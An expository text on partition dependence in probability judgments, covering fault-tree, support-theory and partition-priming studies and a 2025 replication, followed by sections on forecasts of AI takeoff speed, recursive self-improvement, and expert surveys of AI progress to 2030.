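A forecaster who divides her credence equally among the possibilities gets different probabilities if she lists them differently, as Davidson would have if he had listed his models differently. Psychologists have found that people who are only trying to report what they believe also give different probabilities when someone divides the possibilities differently. They call this *partition dependence*.

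### A car that won't start

A fault tree sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that won't start, with seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cars that wouldn't start and say how many belonged to each branch.

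Another group of mechanics saw the tree without three of its branches. "All other problems" should then have grown by the number of cars the first group had assigned to the missing branches, but it grew by only about half as much. Suppose the first group put 40 cars in those three branches and 8 under "other". The second group should have put 48 under "other", but at that rate would have put only 28. The remaining 20 cars went to the branches still on the page, which made those faults look more common than they were. People who weren't mechanics did worse. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important.

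So a catch-all is likely to get too little probability if a person sets it by looking at the rest of the list. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this shortfall. People may not think of causes they can't see, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The main reason was that people didn't think of the missing causes, and uncertainty about the branches added to the shortfall. Russo and Kolzow traced none of it to trust in the tree.

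### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of such results. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some *support*, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. Her probability for A as against B is

P(A against B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

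If she "unpacks" A into parts A₁ and A₂, their combined support is at least as great as the support for A, because the parts remind her of evidence she would otherwise have missed.

Suppose a councillor's support is 4 for "late" and 6 for "on time", so she gives "late" a probability of 0.40. Someone then replaces "late" with "late because of a strike, because of buried pipes, or for another reason". If each part has a support of 2, the total support for "late" is 6 and its probability rises to 0.50. Unpacking "on time" instead would have lowered the probability of "late".

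With only two descriptions, their probabilities always sum to one. With three or more, judged one at a time, they can sum to more than one. Suppose three scenarios each have a support of 4, but "one of the other two" has a support of only 6, rather than 8, because the councillor doesn't consider the two separately. Each scenario then gets a probability of 4/(4 + 6) = 0.40, and the total is 1.2. Anyone who collects probabilities by asking about one scenario at a time should expect totals above one.

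### The hottest day of the week

Forgetting can't explain everything, because some lists have no forgettable items. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich used the days of the week. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The event is the same, but dividing probability equally among the possibilities gives it 1/2 with the first wording and 1/7 with the second.

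Ninety-four American students answered this question and two similar ones, about a women's lacrosse league and the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index. Of those who got the yes-or-no wording, 19% answered 1/2 and 19% gave the equal share of the full list (1/7 for Sunday). Of those who got the full-list wording, 8% answered 1/2 and 49% gave the equal share.

Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the full-list wording simply makes any event sound less likely. They asked 42 students how likely it was that the warmest day would be a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the full list now has the higher equal share, 71%. The average answer was 72% with the full-list wording and 61% with the other wording.

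They also tried a question on which people had some evidence. A company would offer jobs to 10 of 100 applicants, and 73 students read part of a letter that called one applicant, K.T., cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median probability that she would get an offer was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the other. (The 1/10 here is more than an equal share. It is the actual rate of job offers, so the students who stayed near it may have been reasoning better.)

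### Adjusting too little

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start from equal shares over the listed events and then adjust too little towards what they believe. A simple way to write this, for a list of K events, is

stated probability = w × 1/K + (1 − w) × b

where b is the person's own belief and w is the weight that equal shares keep.

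Suppose a woman has seen a forecast of rain for Sunday and would, on reflection, give Sunday a 0.10 probability of being the hottest day of the week. Let w be 0.4. With the yes-or-no wording, K = 2, and she says 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.26. With the full list, K = 7, and she says 0.4 × 1/7 + 0.6 × 0.10, or about 0.12. If she answered the yes-or-no question for each day, her seven answers would sum to 2.0.

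The formula is the same as for a minimum probability, with w in place of Ke. A forecaster who applies a minimum may therefore be adding weight on equal shares to credences that already give them some. If she states credences with a weight of 15% on equal shares and then applies a 5% minimum to each of three scenarios, the total weight on equal shares is about 28%.

Fox and Clemen found in five studies that people's probabilities depend on how the options are listed, both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. They argue that forgotten items, unclear categories and a wish to please the experimenter can't fully explain this. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, report a related habit in problems where people learn something that rules out some possibilities. People divide the possibilities into cases that seem interchangeable, remove the ones that have been ruled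 out and count the rest, so their answers change with how the cases are worded and grouped.

### The 2025 replication

The studies from 2003 were small. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five with 603 Americans recruited online. It was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before any data were collected. Each person answered every question, always in the same one of the two wordings. In the questions, IBM replaced a company that was no longer in the index, and the University of Michigan replaced a team that was no longer in the league.

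| Event | Equal share: yes-or-no / full list | Mean answer: yes-or-no / full list | Effect size | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50% / 14% | 27.7% / 25.1% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| IBM is the day's best share | 50% / 3% | 19.8% / 18.0% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
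| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the gap between the two means in standard deviations. All five gaps were in the predicted direction, but the one for IBM could easily be due to chance. The lacrosse gap was statistically significant in a test that compares ranks (p = 0.021) but not in one that compares means (p = 0.075). The other three gaps were clear. Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003, when d was about 0.55 for the first three questions together, 0.87 for the weekday question and 0.47 for the job question.

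The last column is the gap between the means divided by the gap between the equal shares, which gives w if the formula is right and everyone used the list that the wording suggested. Many people didn't use that list. A third of those who got the yes-or-no question about Sunday answered within five percentage points of 1/7, so they had evidently counted the days themselves. Among people who do use the suggested list, w may therefore be higher than 0.15. Even so, the estimates range from 0.04 to 0.47, so nobody can use w from one question to correct the answers to another.

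In the fourth study, people chose between $10 for certain and a bet that paid $50 if one named share rose more than any other in the index. The bet's expected value is $25 at a probability of 1/2 and $1.67 at 1/30. In 2003, 23% took the bet with the yes-or-no wording and 11% with the full-list wording, a difference that was barely significant on a one-sided test. Ding and Feldman found 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction that is consistent with no effect. But the original researchers had paid some randomly chosen people according to their choices, whereas the new bets were hypothetical. Espinosa (2024), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, a published review of the plan, called this an important deviation because people think harder when money is at stake.

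Answering everything in one sitting may also have weakened the effect. Ding and Feldman asked for the probability that each event would happen and then that it wouldn't, which could lead anyone to think of two possibilities. Among people who got the IBM question first, the means were 21.9% and 13.9%, a much wider gap than in the whole sample. But only one of two tests met the strict threshold set for this comparison, and Ding and Feldman concluded that order probably mattered very little.

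They called the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies showed the effect. They counted the first study only by deciding, after seeing the data, that an effect on two of its three questions was enough. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". The two verdicts differ mainly in how strict a standard they use for a successful replication. There is good evidence that partition dependence affects the probabilities people state, but only poor evidence that it changes what they do with their money.

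### Ranges show it too

The list of options also affects people's judgments when they give a range instead of a single probability. Smithson and Segale (2009), in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, asked people without special training for lower and upper probabilities in two studies, and both bounds depended on the suggested list. Walley's formulas give the same range however the other categories are divided, but they can only be used with a count of past cases.

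One encouraging difference was that some people widened their range to cover both lists when the wording suggested one and the correct list was another. For the Sunday question, such a range would include both 1/7 and 1/2. A person who has to give a single number can't show that she is torn between two ways of counting.

### What reduces the effect

The best-supported remedy is knowledge of the subject. Fox and Clemen found less bias among people who knew more, and mechanics recovered more of the missing branches than other people did. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people with more knowledge were more accurate and less biased when judging fault trees, but still didn't adjust completely. Expertise in probability doesn't always prevent the bias, since Fox and Clemen found it among leading decision analysts.

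Asking for frequencies may help a little. Tversky and Koehler found that when people judged scenarios separately, their estimates exceeded the proper total by less if they estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. But the mechanics were already giving their estimates as numbers of cars out of 100, and they still failed to account for half of what the list left out.

Another remedy is to ask about the same event with several different lists. In the Sunday example, the woman's two answers differ by about 0.143, and the equal shares differ by 0.357. Dividing the first difference by the second gives w = 0.4, and either answer then gives 0.10 as her own belief. This assumes that w is the same for both lists. She may also remember her first answer and repeat it. Ding and Feldman didn't test the method, because each person saw only one wording. Still, if her answers differ widely, she learns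 that she has no settled opinion.

Cumulative questions avoid the need to choose categories. Instead of dividing 100 percentage points among opening dates for the tram line, the councillor says how likely it is to be open by each date. Suppose she holds her original credences and w is 0.2:

| Method | On time | Up to a year late | Later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own belief | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
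| Three categories | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| The middle category split into four | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Cumulative questions | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

If the pull works as in the formula, asking about extra dates within the year leaves the last row unchanged, whereas splitting the middle category raises that category's total. Cumulative questions make her answer depend less on the list, but they don't make it accurate. Each one has a yes-or-no answer, so it pulls her towards 1/2, which puts too much probability on very late dates. The case for using them also rests more on arithmetic than on experiments.

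### Is it a mistake?

A person who knows little about cars can reasonably raise her probability for a fault because a fault tree lists it. Whoever drew the tree presumably knew which faults were common and gave them their own branches, so the list is evidence, and she has little of her own. The finding that knowledge reduces the effect fits this explanation as well as it fits a bias, because an informed person has less to learn from the list.

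The experiments count against this as a full explanation. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree was, but this didn't account for the missing probability. The differing answers to the Sunday question are even harder to defend, because everyone knows that a week has seven days and neither wording gives any information about the weather. Someone who answers 26% to one wording and 12% to the other has contradicted herself, even if either number would be reasonable on its own.

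Whether a list of scenarios is evidence about their probabilities depends on how its author chose them. If a survey asks about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, respondents may infer that each has a probability of a third, even if no one meant to imply that. The experts who chose the Government Office for Science's five AI futures voted for the most diverse and informative ones, so a future's place on that list is no reason to give it a fifth of the probability. A forecaster who writes her own list has even less reason to treat it as evidence, because she can't learn anything new from it.

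## Probabilities for slow and fast AI takeoff

*AI takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Most forecasters consider the same four scenarios: slow, moderate, fast and no takeoff. They give these scenarios very different probabilities, partly because they define "slow" and "fast" differently. They also disagree about whether AI that helps with AI research will keep speeding up its own improvement.

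### Two ways to define the speeds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts, he defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a fast one as taking minutes to days. A three-week takeoff falls between "days" and "months", so a forecaster who wants her probabilities to sum to one has to adjust a boundary.

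In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. These two items aren't a partition either. If growth stays at 3% a year, output doubles about every 23 years and neither of these faster doublings happens, so the list needs a third item, "no takeoff".

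A comment apparently written by Christiano on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple growth path. AI does the same work as people, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows 3% a year.

| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
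| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Output more than doubles between years 0 and 4, before the first one-year doubling, so Christiano would call this takeoff slow. If AI reaches the human level in year 2 and is far beyond it by year 5, the transition takes three years, so Bostrom would call the same takeoff moderate.

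If AI's output grew tenfold a year, the economy's first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about 12% as much as people. The economy would have grown by about 26% in the previous four years, so Christiano would call the takeoff fast. Bostrom would still call it moderate if AI took a year or two to go from human-level to far more capable.

The commenter gave fast takeoff 30% on the output test and later raised this to "more like a 40-50% chance", but didn't specify how much of the remaining probability belonged to "no takeoff".

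In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the test because he thinks people could lose the ability to influence how AI turns out long before economic growth speeds up. The test also ties the speed of takeoff to its date. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years should usually expect a fast takeoff by this definition, because weaker systems won't have had time to double the economy.

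### A jump, a curve or a bottleneck

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a sudden takeoff, has compared AI research to the first nuclear reactor. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite in layers. As long as each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction died away. When the average reached about 1.0006, the reaction grew, doubling roughly every two minutes. The builders had added material at a steady pace, but the pile behaved very differently once the average passed one. If AI research has a similar threshold, years of steady progress before it are little reason to expect steady progress after it.

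Yudkowsky also points to human evolution. Our brains are only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and similar in structure, yet we have been to the moon while chimpanzees have almost no technology. A modest improvement in the right abilities might therefore greatly increase what AI can do.

Christiano replies that evolution selected only weakly for technological skill until late in the process, because apes that were slightly better at technology gained little from it, whereas AI companies improve whatever makes their systems useful. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one and made money from it. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AI arrives. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then.

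Yudkowsky answers that an AI can be very good at research before anyone lets it build houses or treat patients. Regulation and slow adoption could keep it from affecting economic output until late in the takeoff. This is a strong objection to Christiano's test, but a weaker one to his claim that capabilities will grow continuously.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found few near-term questions on which their views implied different probabilities. One was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. If each number follows from its author's view of takeoff, the result favours Yudkowsky's view by two to one, and someone who had given that view 30% should now give it about 46%. But a person can underestimate progress in mathematics without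 being wrong about takeoff, so the update should be smaller.

A third group expects bottlenecks to stop or greatly slow takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's computing needs to a hundredth, training still takes 50.5% of the original computing power. Overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and improving the same process further adds almost nothing.

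Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they are useful. In an extreme version, an AI system's capability is T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also increases. Past algorithmic progress seems to have helped large systems more than small ones, possibly because researchers expected more computing power every year and looked for methods that would use it. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for other methods.

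Some sceptics add that getting good at solving real problems requires practice on them, and that such problems arise slowly. If so, AI might improve very quickly at algorithms and mathematics while the economy hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *narrow* acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would be a fast takeoff if measured by progress in AI research but no takeoff by Christiano's test, so a forecaster has to decide which scenario includes it before she divides her probability.

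### From assumptions to a distribution

A forecaster can build a model of AI progress instead of judging the probabilities of slow and fast takeoff directly. The forecaster gives each uncertain input a range, runs the model thousands of times with inputs drawn from those ranges, and counts how often each outcome occurs.

Davidson's 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* models in detail how AI works, which he had left out of his 2021 prior. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He measures the gap between these two levels in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation.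 In the model, effective compute grows faster as takeoff proceeds because investment rises and AI takes over more of the research. The median takeoff time is about three years.

Davidson's probabilities are about 10% for a takeoff lasting under three months, 25% for under a year, 50% for under three years and 80% for under ten. These are cumulative, so each includes the ones before it, and the remaining 20% covers everything slower.

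The result depends heavily on the assumed 10,000-fold gap in effective compute. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year, and one common estimate for yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency is threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year. At that pace, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about three and a half years even if AI contributed nothing new to research. A hundredfold gap would take less than two years, and a millionfold gap more than five. Forecasters who agree about feedback can therefore still disagree about the length of takeoff because they assume different gaps.

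Eth and Davidson (2025), researchers at Forethought, argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI did all AI research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Whether it would depends mainly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, and progress slows down. If r is 1.2, each takes 11% less time, and progress speeds up until r falls or software runs out of room for improvement.

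In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that once AI has automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will be compressed into less than one. That 60% includes about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. The other 40% covers a smaller acceleration or none.

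Their inputs are r, the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. They let r range from 0.4 to 3.6 and spread probability evenly over its logarithm. This is the log-uniform prior from the discussion of indifference, and the choice matters a great deal here, because feedback sustains itself only if r is above one:

| Quantity with evenly spread probability | Chance that r starts above 1 |
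|---|---|
| Effort needed per doubling of efficiency (1/r) | 32% |
| Logarithm of r | 58% |
| r | 81% |

All three rows use the same limits. The logarithm is a reasonable compromise because it treats r and 1/r alike, but the probabilities still depend on which quantity is assumed to be uniformly distributed, as in the cube factory problem, and here that choice has real consequences. Better measurements of r would help more than a better argument for any of the rows.

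The AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, released a newer model of AI takeoff in late 2025. It separates writing code from *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments worth running. Automating code speeds up research only until computing power for experiments becomes scarce. After that, takeoff in the model depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, even with a fixed supply of chips. The assumption about research taste matters most, but it is one of the hardest to check because forecasters have much less data on research taste than on coding.

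### Is AI's help with AI research feeding on itself?

By September 2026 there was some direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

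(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is again r, and they estimate it at about 1. The 6.5 implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with recent experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At the start of that period, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. By 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, according to the document published with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. A fourfold gain is two doublings over 16 points, so productivity doubled every 8 points, or rose about 9% per point. That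 is well short of the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate.

The gap offers limited reassurance, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is increasing. If both doublings had come in the last 8 points, productivity would now be doubling every 4 points, which is past the threshold. The threshold also depends on the return to research. If that return were 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would be a doubling every 8.6 points, which the reported gain already meets. The gap would be wider if the true gain was only twofold, because productivity would then have doubled just once in 16 points.

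Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note about the paper (METR, 2026), they call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but the paper gives no probability for one.

The value of 1.9 comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a survey of the evidence by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress.

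Under the simple rule above, an r of 1.9, the top of that range, makes progress ten times faster after 7 doublings of efficiency, an improvement of about 130-fold. At the bottom of the range, an r of 1.2, the same speedup requires 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, and software may reach its limits before then. Chan and colleagues say that the estimates are uncertain and that the evidence on computing bottlenecks is mixed. They conclude that an explosion is possible and urge governments to prepare, but they don't give the explosion a probability in their main argument.

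They also report new measurements from Anthropic, in which the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is a remarkable change in five months, although the company used its own models to make the ratings. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI did work that nobody would otherwise have done, or smaller if people spent a lot of time checking it.

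Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made a similar objection to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an earlier account of the same trend. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he argues that the company had shown only faster coding under human control, and that further progress needs new ideas. His point about ideas is more useful than his point about control, because a feedback loop can speed up while people still supervise it. Cunningham and colleagues note another Anthropic result that is relevant to his point about ideas. The company's newest model made better decisions about research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

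Results from independent tests have been less impressive. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain cost about $2,500 of human work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think such agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, similarly concluded in May 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive,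 but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the threshold at which AI progress sustains itself, using a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. It finds that more productive research can speed up progress without bringing it any closer to that threshold. More chips could do the same. A year of fast progress is therefore weak evidence of feedback unless the forecaster can subtract the effects of these other causes. In the model, companies that learn from one another's improvements can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone, so measurements from a single company could miss the crossing.

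### Which event has the probability?

The most widely quoted number of 2026 is Clark's prediction in May, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), of at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median probability of a threefold acceleration in effective compute by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong records. These figures are compatible with Clark's, because his is a minimum probability for automation and by itself implies nothing about whether progress then accelerates.

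If there is a 60% chance of automation by 2028, and Davidson and Houlden are right that automation would then have a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, the probability of both is 36%. That includes a 12% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. The remaining 64% consists of 40% for no automation by then and 24% for automation with a smaller acceleration. Unlike the separate headline forecasts, these three scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. But none of the forecasters has endorsed this combination, and they may not mean the same thing by automation.

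None of them states a minimum probability for every scenario or reserves a definite share for scenarios nobody has described. Political resistance is one reason to want such a reserve. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A model whose only inputs are chips, researchers and algorithms does not account for such opposition.

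### Scenarios without probabilities

Official bodies have mostly listed scenarios without assigning them probabilities. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, treats a slowdown, continued progress at the current pace and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030, and the OECD lists four scenarios.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of this practice in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They endorse no forecast, because forecasting methods are immature and people with the same training and data reach very different conclusions. They recommend planning for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, instead of debating precise probabilities. Military planners already do this when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first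 agreeing how likely it is.

This is good advice about whether to have a plan, but it is less helpful to an official deciding how much to spend on one, since money spent preparing for a fast takeoff can't also be spent preparing for a slow one. She would spend differently if she gave a fast takeoff a probability of 2% instead of 40%, and either could count as "plausible". Calling a scenario plausible implies that its probability is above some unstated minimum, but not how far above.

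## Expert surveys of AI progress by 2030

Unlike the OECD, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities. Economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public divided 100% among its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. This is the clearest recent case of informed people assigning probabilities to scenarios that someone else wrote. Their answers are harder to interpret than they look, partly because the institute asked them to predict what a panel of experts will say in 2030, which isn't quite the same as predicting what AI will be able to do.

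### Three descriptions of 2030

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | Projects that took years take months or days |
| Software | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all the freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
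| Writing | Decent short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | High-quality novels | Books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with AI negotiating the contract |
| Robots | Unload the dishwasher in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people do, and drive taxis wherever people can drive | Help in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if an AI system can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The institute warned respondents that progress might be slow in one area and rapid in another, and told them to judge by which scenario matched best overall.

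### What people answered

The institute invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 69 economists and 52 AI experts, who worked in the AI industry or AI policy, met its criteria. It also surveyed 401 members of the public and 38 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

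Because so few people replied, those who took part may differ from those who didn't. The economists who replied were younger and more often European than the full group invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners. The institute reweighted their answers by experience and continent, but reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as a stronger interest in AI.

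The institute also checked whether each person's answers were coherent. The three probabilities had to sum to one, and a person's overall forecast for the economy had to fit their forecasts for the separate scenarios. For example, someone who expects growth of 2%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios can't expect 4% overall. People whose answers failed a check could revise them. If they didn't, the institute dropped or kept the answers depending on which check they had failed. It reports that this process changed the group results only slightly.

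The economists' group results are roughly coherent too. Their median forecasts for annual growth up to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives 2.47%, and their median overall forecast was 2.5%. (Medians don't have to combine this neatly.)

| Group | Slow: mean | Moderate: mean | Rapid: mean | Slow: middle half of answers | Rapid: middle half of answers |
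|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 17–60% | 7–20% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 17–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 30–66% | 5–15% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 20–60% | 5–25% |

The groups' average probabilities for the slow scenario are within seven percentage points of one another, but the middle half of the economists' answers spans 43 points. The economists' average of 38.6% is a linear pool of very different opinions, so it would be wrong to describe it as a view that economists share.

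The choice between median and mean matters most for the rapid scenario. The median economist gave it 10%, but a minority with much higher probabilities raised the mean to 14%. A news story could report either number as the economists' probability of rapid progress.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

Economists may disagree about growth because they expect different amounts of AI progress, or because they disagree about how capable AI would affect the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the main cause was disagreement about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that it was disagreement about AI's economic effects.

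Its researchers fitted a probability distribution to each economist's growth forecasts and pooled the distributions. They then divided the variance of the pool, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, into four parts. For growth up to 2030, the parts were:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
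| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The last figure is tiny because the economists don't expect rapid AI progress to change growth much. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 6.7% probability and another gives it 20%, the two ends of the middle half of responses. If both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. The economists differed much more about growth within a single scenario. The middle half of their forecasts for the moderate scenario ran from 2.2% to 3.0%.

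The finding therefore depends on whom the institute asked. Some writers think that advanced AI could raise economic growth to about 30% a year. If both economists expected that much growth in the rapid scenario, the gap between their probabilities for it, 6.7% and 20%, would put their growth forecasts nearly four percentage points apart, and their disagreement about AI would matter a great deal. The institute acknowledges that its sample may leave out people with the most extreme views.

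The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because the institute asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall. It therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate, where the economists differed most, as disagreement about economics. This probably doesn't overturn the result. The median growth forecasts for those two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so even the wide spread in the economists' probabilities for them would explain roughly 1 or 2% of the variance, compared with 16.1%.

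Two people can also agree that progress will be "rapid" but imagine AI with different abilities. The institute read people's written explanations and found that those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. It concluded that the ambiguity had only a limited effect.

### What the panel's 23% meant

The institute had already used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025, it has sent monthly questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It plans to continue for three years and to score the forecasts as the outcomes become known.

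In its first report on LEAP, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match the rapid scenario. Critics noticed that no panelist had given such a probability. The institute had asked the experts to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. That percentage can differ from the scenario's probability, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election.

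Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

- the probability that progress will be rapid
- the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice
- the share of panelists who will choose "rapid"

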